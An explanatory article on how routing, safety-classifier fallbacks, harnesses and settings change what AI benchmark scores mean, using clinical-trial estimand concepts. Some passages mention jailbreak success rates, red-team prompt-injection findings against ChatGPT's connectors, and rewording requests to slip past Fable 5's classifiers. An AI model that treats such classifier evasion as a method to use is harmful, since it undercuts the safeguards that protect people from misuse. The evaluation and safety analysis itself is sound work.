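# What an AI evaluation tested when routing, fallbacks and settings vary

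## How one model name can stand for several systems

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, grades the answers and reports a score under the model's name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives two scores for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond. The score was 93.18% when a weaker model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

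A model name is only the label that a user requests. Providers change the system behind it for everyday reasons, such as cutting costs, handling heavy demand or blocking misuse. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) reviewed the public documentation of eight AI platforms and serving programs and found that several of them describe this switching as normal behavior.

### The parts of a served system

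A "served system" is everything that produces an answer. Most people use "the model" to mean the weights, which are the numbers set by training. The served system also includes other parts, which are easier to change than the weights.

- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or a developer places ahead of the user's message. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. It also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on that later model's tests and safeguards.
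- Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and can block or redirect a request.
- Settings include the reasoning effort (how much computation the model spends before it answers) and the verbosity. OpenAI ran its severe-risk tests of GPT-5 at a higher verbosity than customers could select in the API, the interface through which programs send requests. The 74.9% that it announced at launch on the coding test SWE-bench came from the medium setting.
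- Tools such as web search bring in outside material. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, while many API requests run without it.
- The serving route is the chain of companies, data centers and software that handles the request.

The tester adds another layer, the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and limits. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with harnesses that supplied extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. A harness can also change which model answers. Some evaluators ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which automatically sent prompts flagged by the classifiers to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, a flagged prompt was refused unless the evaluator had enabled a retry with Opus 4.8.

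### The path of one request

When a customer sends a question to a commercial AI service, the question's path to an answer can branch at several points. No provider has all of these branch points, and their order varies.

A model name may point to a snapshot, a dated version meant to stay fixed, or to different versions over time. Google's "latest" names for its Gemini models switch to each new release, and Google advises most production applications to use a specific stable model instead. The Decoder reported that OpenAI offered the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant under the API name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". On 10 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a change to that model's style and quality without giving it a new name. Such changes also affect comparisons. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5 card that its figures for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from those published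 at launch.

One model name can refer to two versions on the same day. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but kept the earlier version in Work, its product for longer tasks, and Codex, its product for programming, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

The model behind a name can also depend on the customer's subscription. According to the 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), "GPT-6" in ChatGPT meant GPT-6 Sol for paying users, GPT-6 Luna for users of the free and low-cost Go plans, and GPT-6 Astra for anyone who chose the "Pro" reasoning option. But in early December, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna for free and Go users. Someone testing from a free account could not have told from these two documents which model was answering.

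Usage limits can also change which model answers, depending on how many messages the customer has already sent. A fallback passes a request to another model when the requested one is blocked, unavailable or over its limit. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours before a "mini" version took over. The next month OpenAI replaced the mini model with the newer GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which it left out of the model menu because it served only as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). A tester could therefore reach it in ChatGPT only by using up the allowance. A long test run from one account may do that by accident, so that a smaller model handles the later tasks.

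A request's service tier and host can also affect the result. Providers sell tiers that differ in price and priority, and OpenAI may serve a "Priority" request at the standard tier if a customer's traffic rises too quickly. The tier mainly affects speed, but a slow answer can cause a task to fail if the test has a time limit. Different companies may also host the same model. OpenRouter, which passes requests to such hosts, favors the cheapest by default, takes recent outages into account and uses the remaining hosts as fallbacks. It can also send the request to a different model if the first model's hosts are down, have reached their limits or refuse the request because of its content.

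The variations described so far need not depend on what the customer asked, but two others do. A router chooses which model or configuration handles a request, often by estimating how hard the question is. A safety classifier looks for signs of misuse and may keep a request from reaching the expected model. Even when the request reaches that model, the amount of reasoning may vary with the setting. A model with access to web search may also decide whether to use it, so the same model may answer one question from a source it just found online and the next from what it learned in training.

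Model switches triggered by a question's content are probably more troublesome for a tester than those caused by outages or usage limits. An outage or a usage limit can affect any task, and a rerun on another day may avoid it. A router or classifier tends to divert the same kinds of question every time, so repeating the test does not average out the effect. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, recorded them in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. The two figures use different units and reflect different mixes of questions.

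### GPT-5 and routing by difficulty

Routing by difficulty began as a way to save money, by sending only the hard questions to an expensive model when a cheap one can handle most of them. Earlier research systems such as FrugalGPT matched a strong model's results at much lower cost in some settings. Amazon and Microsoft now sell routers that weigh quality against price. It is less clear how well routers choose. In LLMRouterBench, a 2026 benchmark that Schmalbach cites, several recent methods, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

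When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the name referred to a system with two main models and a router that chose between them. The gpt-5-main model answered quickly, while gpt-5-thinking reasoned at length first. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached the usage limit, a mini version of each model answered the remaining questions. Developers could call gpt-5-thinking and its smaller versions directly through the API, so a test run that way did not involve the router.

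OpenAI kept training the router on live data about when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The same prompt could therefore go to gpt-5-main one month and to gpt-5-thinking the next, even if neither model had changed. Saving each model's weights would not have been enough to repeat a test of the product.

The components differed widely in the system card scores below. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, asked here without web access, and HealthBench Hard consists of difficult health conversations.

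| Measure | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 46% | 55% | 22% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 47% | 40% | 26% |
| HealthBench Hard | 25.5% | 46.2% | 40.3% |

The whole product's score would depend on how the router split the conversations. If it sent a share *p* of the HealthBench Hard conversations to gpt-5-thinking, without regard to difficulty, and the rest to gpt-5-main, the expected score would be 46.2*p* + 25.5(1 − *p*). That is about 28% if *p* is one tenth and about 36% if *p* is one half. A router that picked out the conversations where reasoning helps most would score higher at the same share. OpenAI did not report in the card how the router divided its traffic, so a reader cannot calculate the product's score from the two models' scores.

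Safety results varied in the same way. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that asked for help with non-violent crimes, gpt-5-main gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. In simulated attacks on computer networks, gpt-5-thinking solved no scenario unaided, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario in two of its 30 attempts. A user who is switched to a smaller model after reaching a usage limit therefore does not necessarily get a weaker, and to that extent safer, system.

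None of the scores that OpenAI discusses in the card are for the routed product. OpenAI scored gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking separately, even in the tests for factual errors, where the prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations. An early comparison on live traffic came closest to measuring the product, but it too covered only gpt-5-main, which showed 69% less flattery than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users. OpenAI also had two outside groups attack the finished product. They spent two weeks looking for ways to plant malicious instructions through ChatGPT's connections to other services, and submitted 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. Such testing can expose faults in the whole system, but it doesn't produce an accuracy score.

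### What became of the router

According to The Batch's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router malfunctioned as soon as GPT-5 launched, and OpenAI gave paying users their earlier models back. The following Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings, the last two of which bypassed the router, iAfrica reported. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning models and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

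GPT-5.5 still had automatic switching in June 2026, and users could turn it off in the settings. ChatGPT Enterprise administrators could also redirect the reasoning requests of everyone on "Auto" to a mini model, so an employee's "Auto" could differ from a private subscriber's.

Since August 2026 a single model, first GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Sol, has handled both quick and reasoned answers for Plus and Pro subscribers, who set the amount of thinking themselves. For them, a choice of effort has largely replaced the choice between two sets of weights. Some automatic routing remains. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, extra reasoning can start in ChatGPT Business while a user has "Instant" selected, and a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this. In October OpenAI also told Plus and Pro users that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". By early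 December OpenAI had removed that sentence from the help page, and it is unclear whether the switching has stopped.

OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and old GPT-5 conversations continued on newer models, so nobody can now rerun a test of the original product.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the safety fallback

Claude Fable 5 switches models to guard against misuse. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that watch for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. According to the changelog of its system card, Anthropic later changed another safeguard, on requests about developing frontier language models,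 so that it also triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned access for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. One set of weights therefore has at least three configurations, and the names do not clearly distinguish them. In the same announcement, Anthropic described the biologists' version once as Fable 5 with safeguards removed and once as Mythos 5.

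Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. This is plausible because the models share weights, and it means that results for one can stand in for the other on many tasks, but not on subjects the classifiers cover. Anthropic ran its own cybersecurity tests of Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress. The result is good evidence of how the classifiers perform when no one tries to evade them. It doesn't show what a user of the default service would get, because Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests there.

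Anthropic prefers fallback to refusal because of how it tuned its classifiers. To release Fable 5 quickly, it set them to catch too much rather than too little, so they flag some harmless requests. In biology and chemistry, it diverted most requests. A refusal would leave an honest user with no answer after a false alarm, whereas a fallback provides one from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls its next most capable model. Because false alarms then do less harm to honest users, Anthropic can use a broader classifier to keep Fable 5's stronger capabilities from malicious users.

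An evaluator may prefer a refusal to a fallback, because a fallback's output looks like any other answer and is harder to notice. But a refusal partway through a long task can waste the work already done. LatchBio, which tested the successor model Fable 5.1 on biology, found that on several of its benchmarks most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) of output. It recommended turning on a fallback to avoid losing that work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes a run with two fallback models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5's safeguards triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 partway through, so a single finished task could contain the work of both models.

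## Deciding what the evaluation is meant to measure

When Opus 4.8 finishes a task that Fable 5 began, the evaluator can credit the result to Fable 5, count the task as a failure or leave it out. Each choice produces a different score, and the right one depends on what the evaluator wants to know. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers of Fable 5 chose between a "pure" evaluation, meant to exclude the influence of Opus 4.8, and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. Those two labels cover several questions. Medical researchers have more precise terms for these questions because patients in drug trials often stop taking their drug, switch to another or add a second one.

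### Being assigned a treatment and taking it

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so the groups are alike on average at the start. A later difference in outcomes comes from the treatment or from luck. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as assigned, including patients who stopped early or never started, so it measures the effect of being assigned a treatment. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the patients who followed the plan. It is usually meant to measure the effect of taking the treatment, but it can be badly wrong because patients who follow the plan may differ from those who don't.

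Suppose a drug has no effect on recovery. Researchers assign 100 patients to it and 100 to a dummy pill. Each group has 80 patients with mild illness, 60 of whom recover, and 20 with severe illness, 5 of whom recover. The drug causes nausea, and all 20 severe patients in the drug group stop taking it, while everyone in the other group keeps taking the dummy pill. An intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone assigned to each group, so the recovery rate is 65% in both and the drug correctly appears useless. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who kept taking their pills, which leaves the 80 mild cases in the drug group. Their recovery rate is 75%, against 65% in the other group, so the drug falsely appears to raise recovery by 10 percentage points.

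Now suppose that the drug works and raises the recovery rate of those who take it by 20 points. In the drug group, 76 of the 80 mild patients recover, while the figure for severe patients is still 5 of 20. The intention-to-treat comparison is 81% against 65%, a benefit of 16 points. That is the right figure for a health service deciding whether to offer the drug, if its patients would stop taking it as often as those in the trial. It understates the benefit to someone who keeps taking the drug. The per-protocol comparison, 95% against 65%, overstates that benefit at 30 points. To get 20 points, the researchers would have to compare the 80 takers with the 80 patients in the other group who would also have tolerated the drug, but in a real trial nobody knows exactly who those patients are.

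An evaluator makes the per-protocol mistake by dropping the tasks on which Fable 5 fell back and comparing its score on the remaining tasks with another model's score on the full set. The comparison favors Fable 5 if the dropped tasks are hard science questions, and the other model if they are easier than the rest.

### The estimand framework

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, adopted the intention-to-treat principle in its 1998 guideline on trial statistics, E9. It revisited the principle in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued as nonbinding guidance in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). In the addendum, the ICH questions whether an intention-to-treat effect is always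 the one that matters most to regulators and doctors, though it does not dispute the value of randomization.

An estimand is a precise description of the quantity that a study is meant to estimate. The estimator is the method of calculation, and the estimate is the resulting number. ICH wants researchers to start with the question, then define the estimand, choose the estimator and calculate the estimate. It warns against letting the available data or the method of analysis determine the estimand. An evaluator reverses this order by running a benchmark through whatever interface is available and deciding afterwards what the score means.

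Researchers specify an estimand through four attributes, each of which has a counterpart in an AI evaluation:

- The treatment is what patients receive, along with any alternative for comparison. For an evaluator, this is the served system and the harness around it, and usually a second system to compare.
- The population is the set of patients whom the question concerns. The counterpart is a kind of task, such as the questions that voters ask chatbots.
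- The variable is what researchers record for each patient. An evaluator might record whether each answer passes a check.
- The summary turns the individual results into a comparison, such as a difference in pass rates.

The researchers must also say how they will treat intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. For example, if a patient takes a second drug, their blood pressure no longer reflects the first drug alone, and if a patient dies, there is no blood pressure to measure. Similarly, a fallback means that another model wrote the answer being graded, and a refusal may leave no answer to grade.

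ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, which are measurements that researchers needed but failed to collect. If a tester's computer crashes and loses an answer, the answer is missing. If a safety classifier sends the question to Opus 4.8, no data is missing, and the evaluator has learned something about the service. ICH advises researchers not to treat intercurrent events as a flaw to avoid, since they also happen in ordinary medical practice. A tester who rewords every question until no classifier reacts has removed an event that customers will encounter. Protocol deviations, which are departures from the test plan, are a separate category. Setting the wrong reasoning effort is a deviation even if no fallback occurs, and a fallback can happen in a run that followed the plan exactly.

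The reason for an event may matter as much as the event. ICH gives the example of patients who stop taking a drug because it is toxic and patients who stop because it does not work. Researchers may treat the two groups differently if they record why each patient stopped. An evaluator may likewise want to count a fallback triggered by a safety classifier, because customers who asked the same question would get it too. The evaluator may want to rerun a task that fell back because of a brief outage. To treat the two cases differently, the evaluator needs a record of what caused each fallback.

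Some events no longer count as intercurrent events once the evaluator describes the treatment fully. In the ICH example, researchers can define a treatment as drug A added to background therapy B, "dosed as required". Changes in the dose of B are then part of the treatment and need no further handling. Similarly, an evaluator can define the system being tested as "Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 as required", which makes a safety fallback part of the system's normal operation. But every fallback is an intercurrent event if the evaluator means to test Fable 5 alone.

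AI researchers lack a shared definition of "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials that randomly give people access to AI, reviews how organizations use the word. RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help that AI might give to people attempting serious harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. A reader who compared uplift figures from the three organizations would therefore be comparing different estimands.

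The framework is not fully settled. In December 2025, six years after ICH adopted E9(R1), *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) listed topics in the guideline that still needed clarification. AI evaluators can use the framework's distinctions without assuming that statisticians agree on every application.

### Five ways to treat a fallback

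In E9(R1), ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Researchers can use different strategies for different kinds of event, as long as they state which strategy they use for each.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In an evaluation with fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome whether or not the event occurred | As-served score: every answer counts, whichever model gave it |
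| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome, for instance as a failure | Refusal-as-failure score: a refused or handed-over task counts as failed |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the event had not occurred | Safeguards-off score: the same weights without the relevant classifiers |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the event (or only those who would) | Score on tasks that would not trigger a fallback |
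| While on treatment | Use outcomes up to the event | Score for the work done before the handover |

Treatment policy is the strategy closest to intention to treat. It requires the fewest assumptions because the evaluator grades whatever response the service returns, but the fallback model may account for much of a good score. ICH suggests reporting, alongside the main result, the share of patients who used additional medication. The equivalent here is the fallback rate. Two services can have the same as-served score but fallback rates of 2% and 40%, which is a big difference to a buyer who wants the named model.

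As-served scores can also make systems look more alike than their models are. ICH raises this problem for trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If patients in both groups switch to other medicines, their outcomes converge for reasons unrelated to the drugs being tested. Suppose an evaluator compares Fable 5, falling back to Opus 4.8, with Opus 4.8 alone. Let *f* be the share of tasks that fall back and *d* the average difference between the two models on the remaining tasks. If Opus 4.8 does equally well on tasks it receives directly and tasks it receives by fallback, the as-served scores differ by (1 − *f*)*d*. If *f* is 40% and *d* is 20 points, they differ by 12 points. An evaluator trying to show that a new model is no more capable of harm than its predecessor could therefore get a reassuring result only because the predecessor answered many of the new model's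 questions.

The composite strategy counts an event such as a refusal as a failure, which avoids assumptions about what would have happened afterwards. ICH requires a score for failure to reflect a real lack of benefit to the patient. A refusal is a real failure for a developer whose program receives no answer, but scoring it that way misdescribes the service for a customer who would have received a usable answer from Opus 4.8. In a test of dangerous abilities, a refusal is the result the provider wants, even though this strategy scores it as a failure. Fable 5's two GPQA Diamond scores differ because Vals AI used the treatment policy strategy for one and the composite strategy for the other.

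Hypothetical strategies need the most careful wording. ICH points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. Similarly, "if Fable 5 had not fallen back" could mean that Anthropic had switched off the classifiers or that the user had phrased the request so that it did not trigger them. The safeguards-off score corresponds only to the first scenario. A test of reworded requests would also measure how the rewording affects the answer and how easily a user can get past the classifiers.

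A while-on-treatment score suits long tasks in which each step can earn credit. If Fable 5 correctly cleans a data set and Opus 4.8 then takes over the analysis, the evaluator can still grade the cleaning. ICH recommends reporting the timing of the events alongside such results, because a treatment can improve outcomes while it lasts but also shorten the time patients spend on it. Similarly, a model that does excellent work for four commands before a refusal, as in the LatchBio tests, may be of little use to a biologist. This strategy does not apply when a classifier stops a question before the model receives it, because there is no earlier work to grade.

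The principal stratum strategy is the easiest to misuse. A principal stratum is a group defined by what would happen to its members under each treatment, including the treatment they did not receive. With two drugs there are four groups: patients who would have the event on neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both. Researchers observe each patient on only one drug, so they have to infer which group each patient belongs to, usually with strong assumptions. The patients who stayed on a drug are not a principal stratum, and comparing them with those who stayed on the other drug mixes the effects of the drugs with differences between the patients. ICH makes the same objection to the per-protocol analysis, and doubts that any relevant estimand corresponds to it.

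### How a task differs from a patient

An evaluator can restart a task from the same point with a different system, whereas a patient who has taken one drug cannot go back to the first day and take the other. Restarting tasks removes much of the difficulty that led statisticians to build the framework. Both systems can be given identical tasks, while the groups in a randomized trial only resemble each other on average. The evaluator can also run a task with the classifiers off and observe the hypothetical scenario directly, which a medical researcher would have to estimate.

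The advantage has limits. Usually only the provider can switch off the classifiers or grant access to a version without them. The system may change between the two runs. Answers to the same question also vary from run to run, so a single rerun compares one sample of a model's behavior with another. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* raises the more basic objection that a score without classifiers describes a version the public cannot use, while a score with them describes "a moving target", because Anthropic can retune them at any time. The first point is a reason to state the estimand, since some readers do need to know about the version without classifiers. The second applies to any as-served score and limits how long it stays valid.

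Reruns also help identify the tasks that would not trigger a fallback, which a single run cannot do reliably. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 60 never trigger a fallback and 40 trigger one in half of all runs. In a single run, about 80 tasks will finish without a fallback, and about 20 of those will come from the unstable group. An unaided-task score based on that run would include all 80. The attempts at those 20 tasks may also be unusual. If a classifier reacts to the commands that a model writes, the runs without a fallback may be the ones in which the model tried less or took another approach.

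If the evaluator runs each task five times and keeps only the tasks that never fall back, a task that triggers a fallback half the time has about a 3% chance of being kept (0.5⁵). A task that triggers one in ten times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵), so removing tasks that rarely fall back takes more runs. To compare two models, the evaluator must apply the same filter to both and keep only the tasks on which neither falls back. The comparison then doesn't cover the excluded tasks, which for Fable 5 would include most of biology.

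Medical researchers running a trial can usually describe the patients a drug is intended for and recruit people who resemble them, whereas the tasks in a benchmark are often whatever its makers could write and grade. An as-served score depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because the mix of topics determines how often the classifiers trigger a fallback. A buyer who mainly does accounting should expect fewer fallbacks than a general benchmark shows, and a virologist should expect more.

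In AI evaluations with human participants, such as the trials that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers, people with access to AI may ignore it, and people in the group without access may use it anyway. The provider may also update the model during the trial. Researchers need to decide separately how to handle participants who did not use their assigned AI and requests that the assigned AI did not answer. The paper's proposed standards recommend monitoring compliance, keeping the model version fixed, and treating a single study's findings as informative only about "a specific configuration".

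### Estimands for a buyer, a researcher and a safety assessor

The estimands below all concern two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5. The buyer is a biotechnology company that uses Opus 4.8 and is considering Fable 5. The capability researcher wants to know how much more capable the newer weights are. The safety assessor wants to know how much the public service would help someone break into computer networks.

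| | Buyer | Capability researcher | Safety assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Fable 5 through the API at default settings, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5's weights without classifiers, at a fixed reasoning effort in a named harness | Fable 5 as a public customer gets it, with classifiers and fallback on |
| Comparison | Opus 4.8 through the API at default settings | Opus 4.8 without classifiers, at a matched effort in the same harness | Opus 4.8 as a public customer gets it |
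| Tasks | A random sample of the analyses that staff request in a normal month | Every task in a fixed set of biology problems, including those that classifiers would flag | Attacks on a set of simulated company networks by users of a stated skill |
| Outcome for each task | A correct analysis within one hour | A correct final answer | A successful break-in within ten attempts, with rewording allowed |
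| Fallbacks and refusals | Fallback answers count; a refusal with no answer is a failure | Hypothetical: no classifiers run; tasks interrupted by an outage start again | Help from any model counts, including help given before a refusal |
| Summary | Difference in the share of correct analyses | Difference in average accuracy over five runs | Difference in the share of networks breached |

The company is paying for answers and has little reason to care which model produced them, so treatment policy fits. It should still ask for the fallback rate, because with each fallback it would be paying for a newer model to get an answer that its current one could give. If its software cannot accept a different model, for instance because the company has approved only Fable 5 for regulated work, the score that counts refusals as failures fits better.

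For the researcher, an as-served score would mix results from two sets of weights. The cleanest option is to test with safeguards off, but that requires the provider's cooperation. A researcher without that access can compare the models on tasks where neither triggers a fallback, and should then limit the claim to those tasks, saying for example that a model is "better at the biology questions that its classifiers allow" rather than "better at biology".

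The safety assessor's summary differs because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt on a network has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An average over single attempts would give 2%. The assessor also has to count any help the attacker gets from the fallback model, which Anthropic's cybersecurity test in blocking mode left out. An assessor who doubts that the classifiers will work needs a second estimand, with the classifiers off, to learn how much damage could result if they fail.

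### Two tests in which the setup was in dispute

In both of the following cases from 2026, the dispute about a score was largely about the system tested, which is the first attribute of the estimand. The evaluators had made the decisive choice before they asked the first question, and neither dispute depended on a fallback.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an AI must learn to play without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

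ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the standard and adapted harnesses for the preceding model. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide what to note down for later turns. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the "Provider Adapter", keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapted one to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its provider built for it.

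With GPT-6 Astra, the harness also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. On the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasted 99.9% with 62.7%, the best result on each harness, but these came from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the model scored 98.6% on the adapted harness and 62.7% on the standard one. That gap is still very large, and it better isolates the effect of the harness because the effort level is the same.

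The higher score belongs to the combination of model and harness. The Next Web's headline attributes it to the harness and not the model, but no harness would have brought a weak model to 99.9%. OpenAI had made a similar point about the older GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*: commercial developers tune a harness to each model, whereas ARC Prize's was intentionally generic. ARC Prize answered that a standardized approach without provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different estimands. A developer building a product on OpenAI's models would use the memory features and should look at the adapted score.

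An identical harness may not treat all models equally. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked some features of Claude's interface. If it did, the shared conditions favored Claude. Evaluators who specify the same harness for every model still have to check how each provider's interface handles it.

The choice of what to measure can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The *Results* page also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, in the same column as the 100% and 97.72% scores, and this matches the score The Decoder reported in July for the official harness. Anyone who subtracts 7.78% from GPT-6's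 99.95% will credit GPT-6 with an improvement that came partly from a change of harness.

The second dispute concerned election information. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presented a study of more than 150,000 answers from seven AI services, done for Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to reflect what voters search for. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

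NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that Anthropic had objected to part of the test being run through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

The objection is plausible in principle. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* explains that Claude's training data stops at a certain date and that Claude can find current information when web search is enabled. The company used more than 600 variations of its prompts to test whether questions about the midterms triggered a search. A developer who sends the same questions without search could receive last year's deadlines. Gardner's study is about what voters are told, and most voters use an app or a website, so the web version is the right system to test. The nonprofit's reply is therefore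 a strong one. If the web results were similar, the error rate stands regardless of the results from the developer interface. To check this, a reader would need both error rates for the same questions on the same dates, with the search setting stated.

This argument already came up in 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert testers had judged about half of the answers from several AI models inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. Meta dismissed the analysis because the testers had used developer interfaces. States United's *AI and Elections* avoids much of this difficulty by naming its conditions in advance. For the main round, in January and February 2026, its researchers used three setups that a voter can recognize: a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session,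 and Google's AI through an account with a history of reading election-skeptic material.

Gardner's study also shows why the estimand should specify how refusals are counted. When questions about voting were asked in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An error rate calculated only from completed answers would favor a service that declines difficult questions. Counting every attempt without an answer as wrong would give a chatbot that refers voters to their election office the same score as one that gives them a false deadline. Both percentages also combine refusals, which are part of how the service behaves, with technical errors, some of which may be missing data that a rerun could have filled in.

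## Recording which system answered each request

To calculate any of the scores described above, a tester has to know which tasks fell back and which ended in a refusal. The tester can rarely tell this from the answers alone, so logging has to be set up before the first request is sent. A route record lists the model, version, settings and fallbacks that produced the answer to each request. Providers report many of these facts, but in different places, and some appear only if the tester turns on an option.

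### How a refusal turns into a zero

When a classifier stops an API request to Fable 5, the response carries status code 200, the HTTP code for success, according to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*. The refusal appears in the `stop_reason` field, and the answer may be empty. Monitoring software that counts errors will therefore miss the refusal.

An ordinary harness passes the empty answer to the grader, which marks it wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes the evaluation software Inspect. According to *Fallbacks*, part of Inspect's documentation, a refused task typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure".

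Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 hacking tasks. The first attempted all 100 and failed 40. The second failed 20, and a classifier blocked the other 20 before the model began. If the harness saved only the 60% scores, nobody can tell these cases apart. The difference matters to a safety assessor because the second model passed 60 of the 80 tasks it attempted and might pass more if someone got around the classifier.

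### Fable 5 in the apps, in Claude Code and through the API

When a question to Fable 5 is flagged, another model may answer it or it may go unanswered, depending on the product it was sent through.

| Where the tester sends the request | Default result when a classifier flags it | Where the result is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | An Opus model answers | A notice, and a label on the answer |
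| Claude Code | An Opus model answers | A notice, and separate events in the exported log |
| Claude API | A refusal | `stop_reason` in a normal response |
| Claude API with fallback turned on | Another Claude model answers, if one is available | The model name, a handover marker and a list of attempts |

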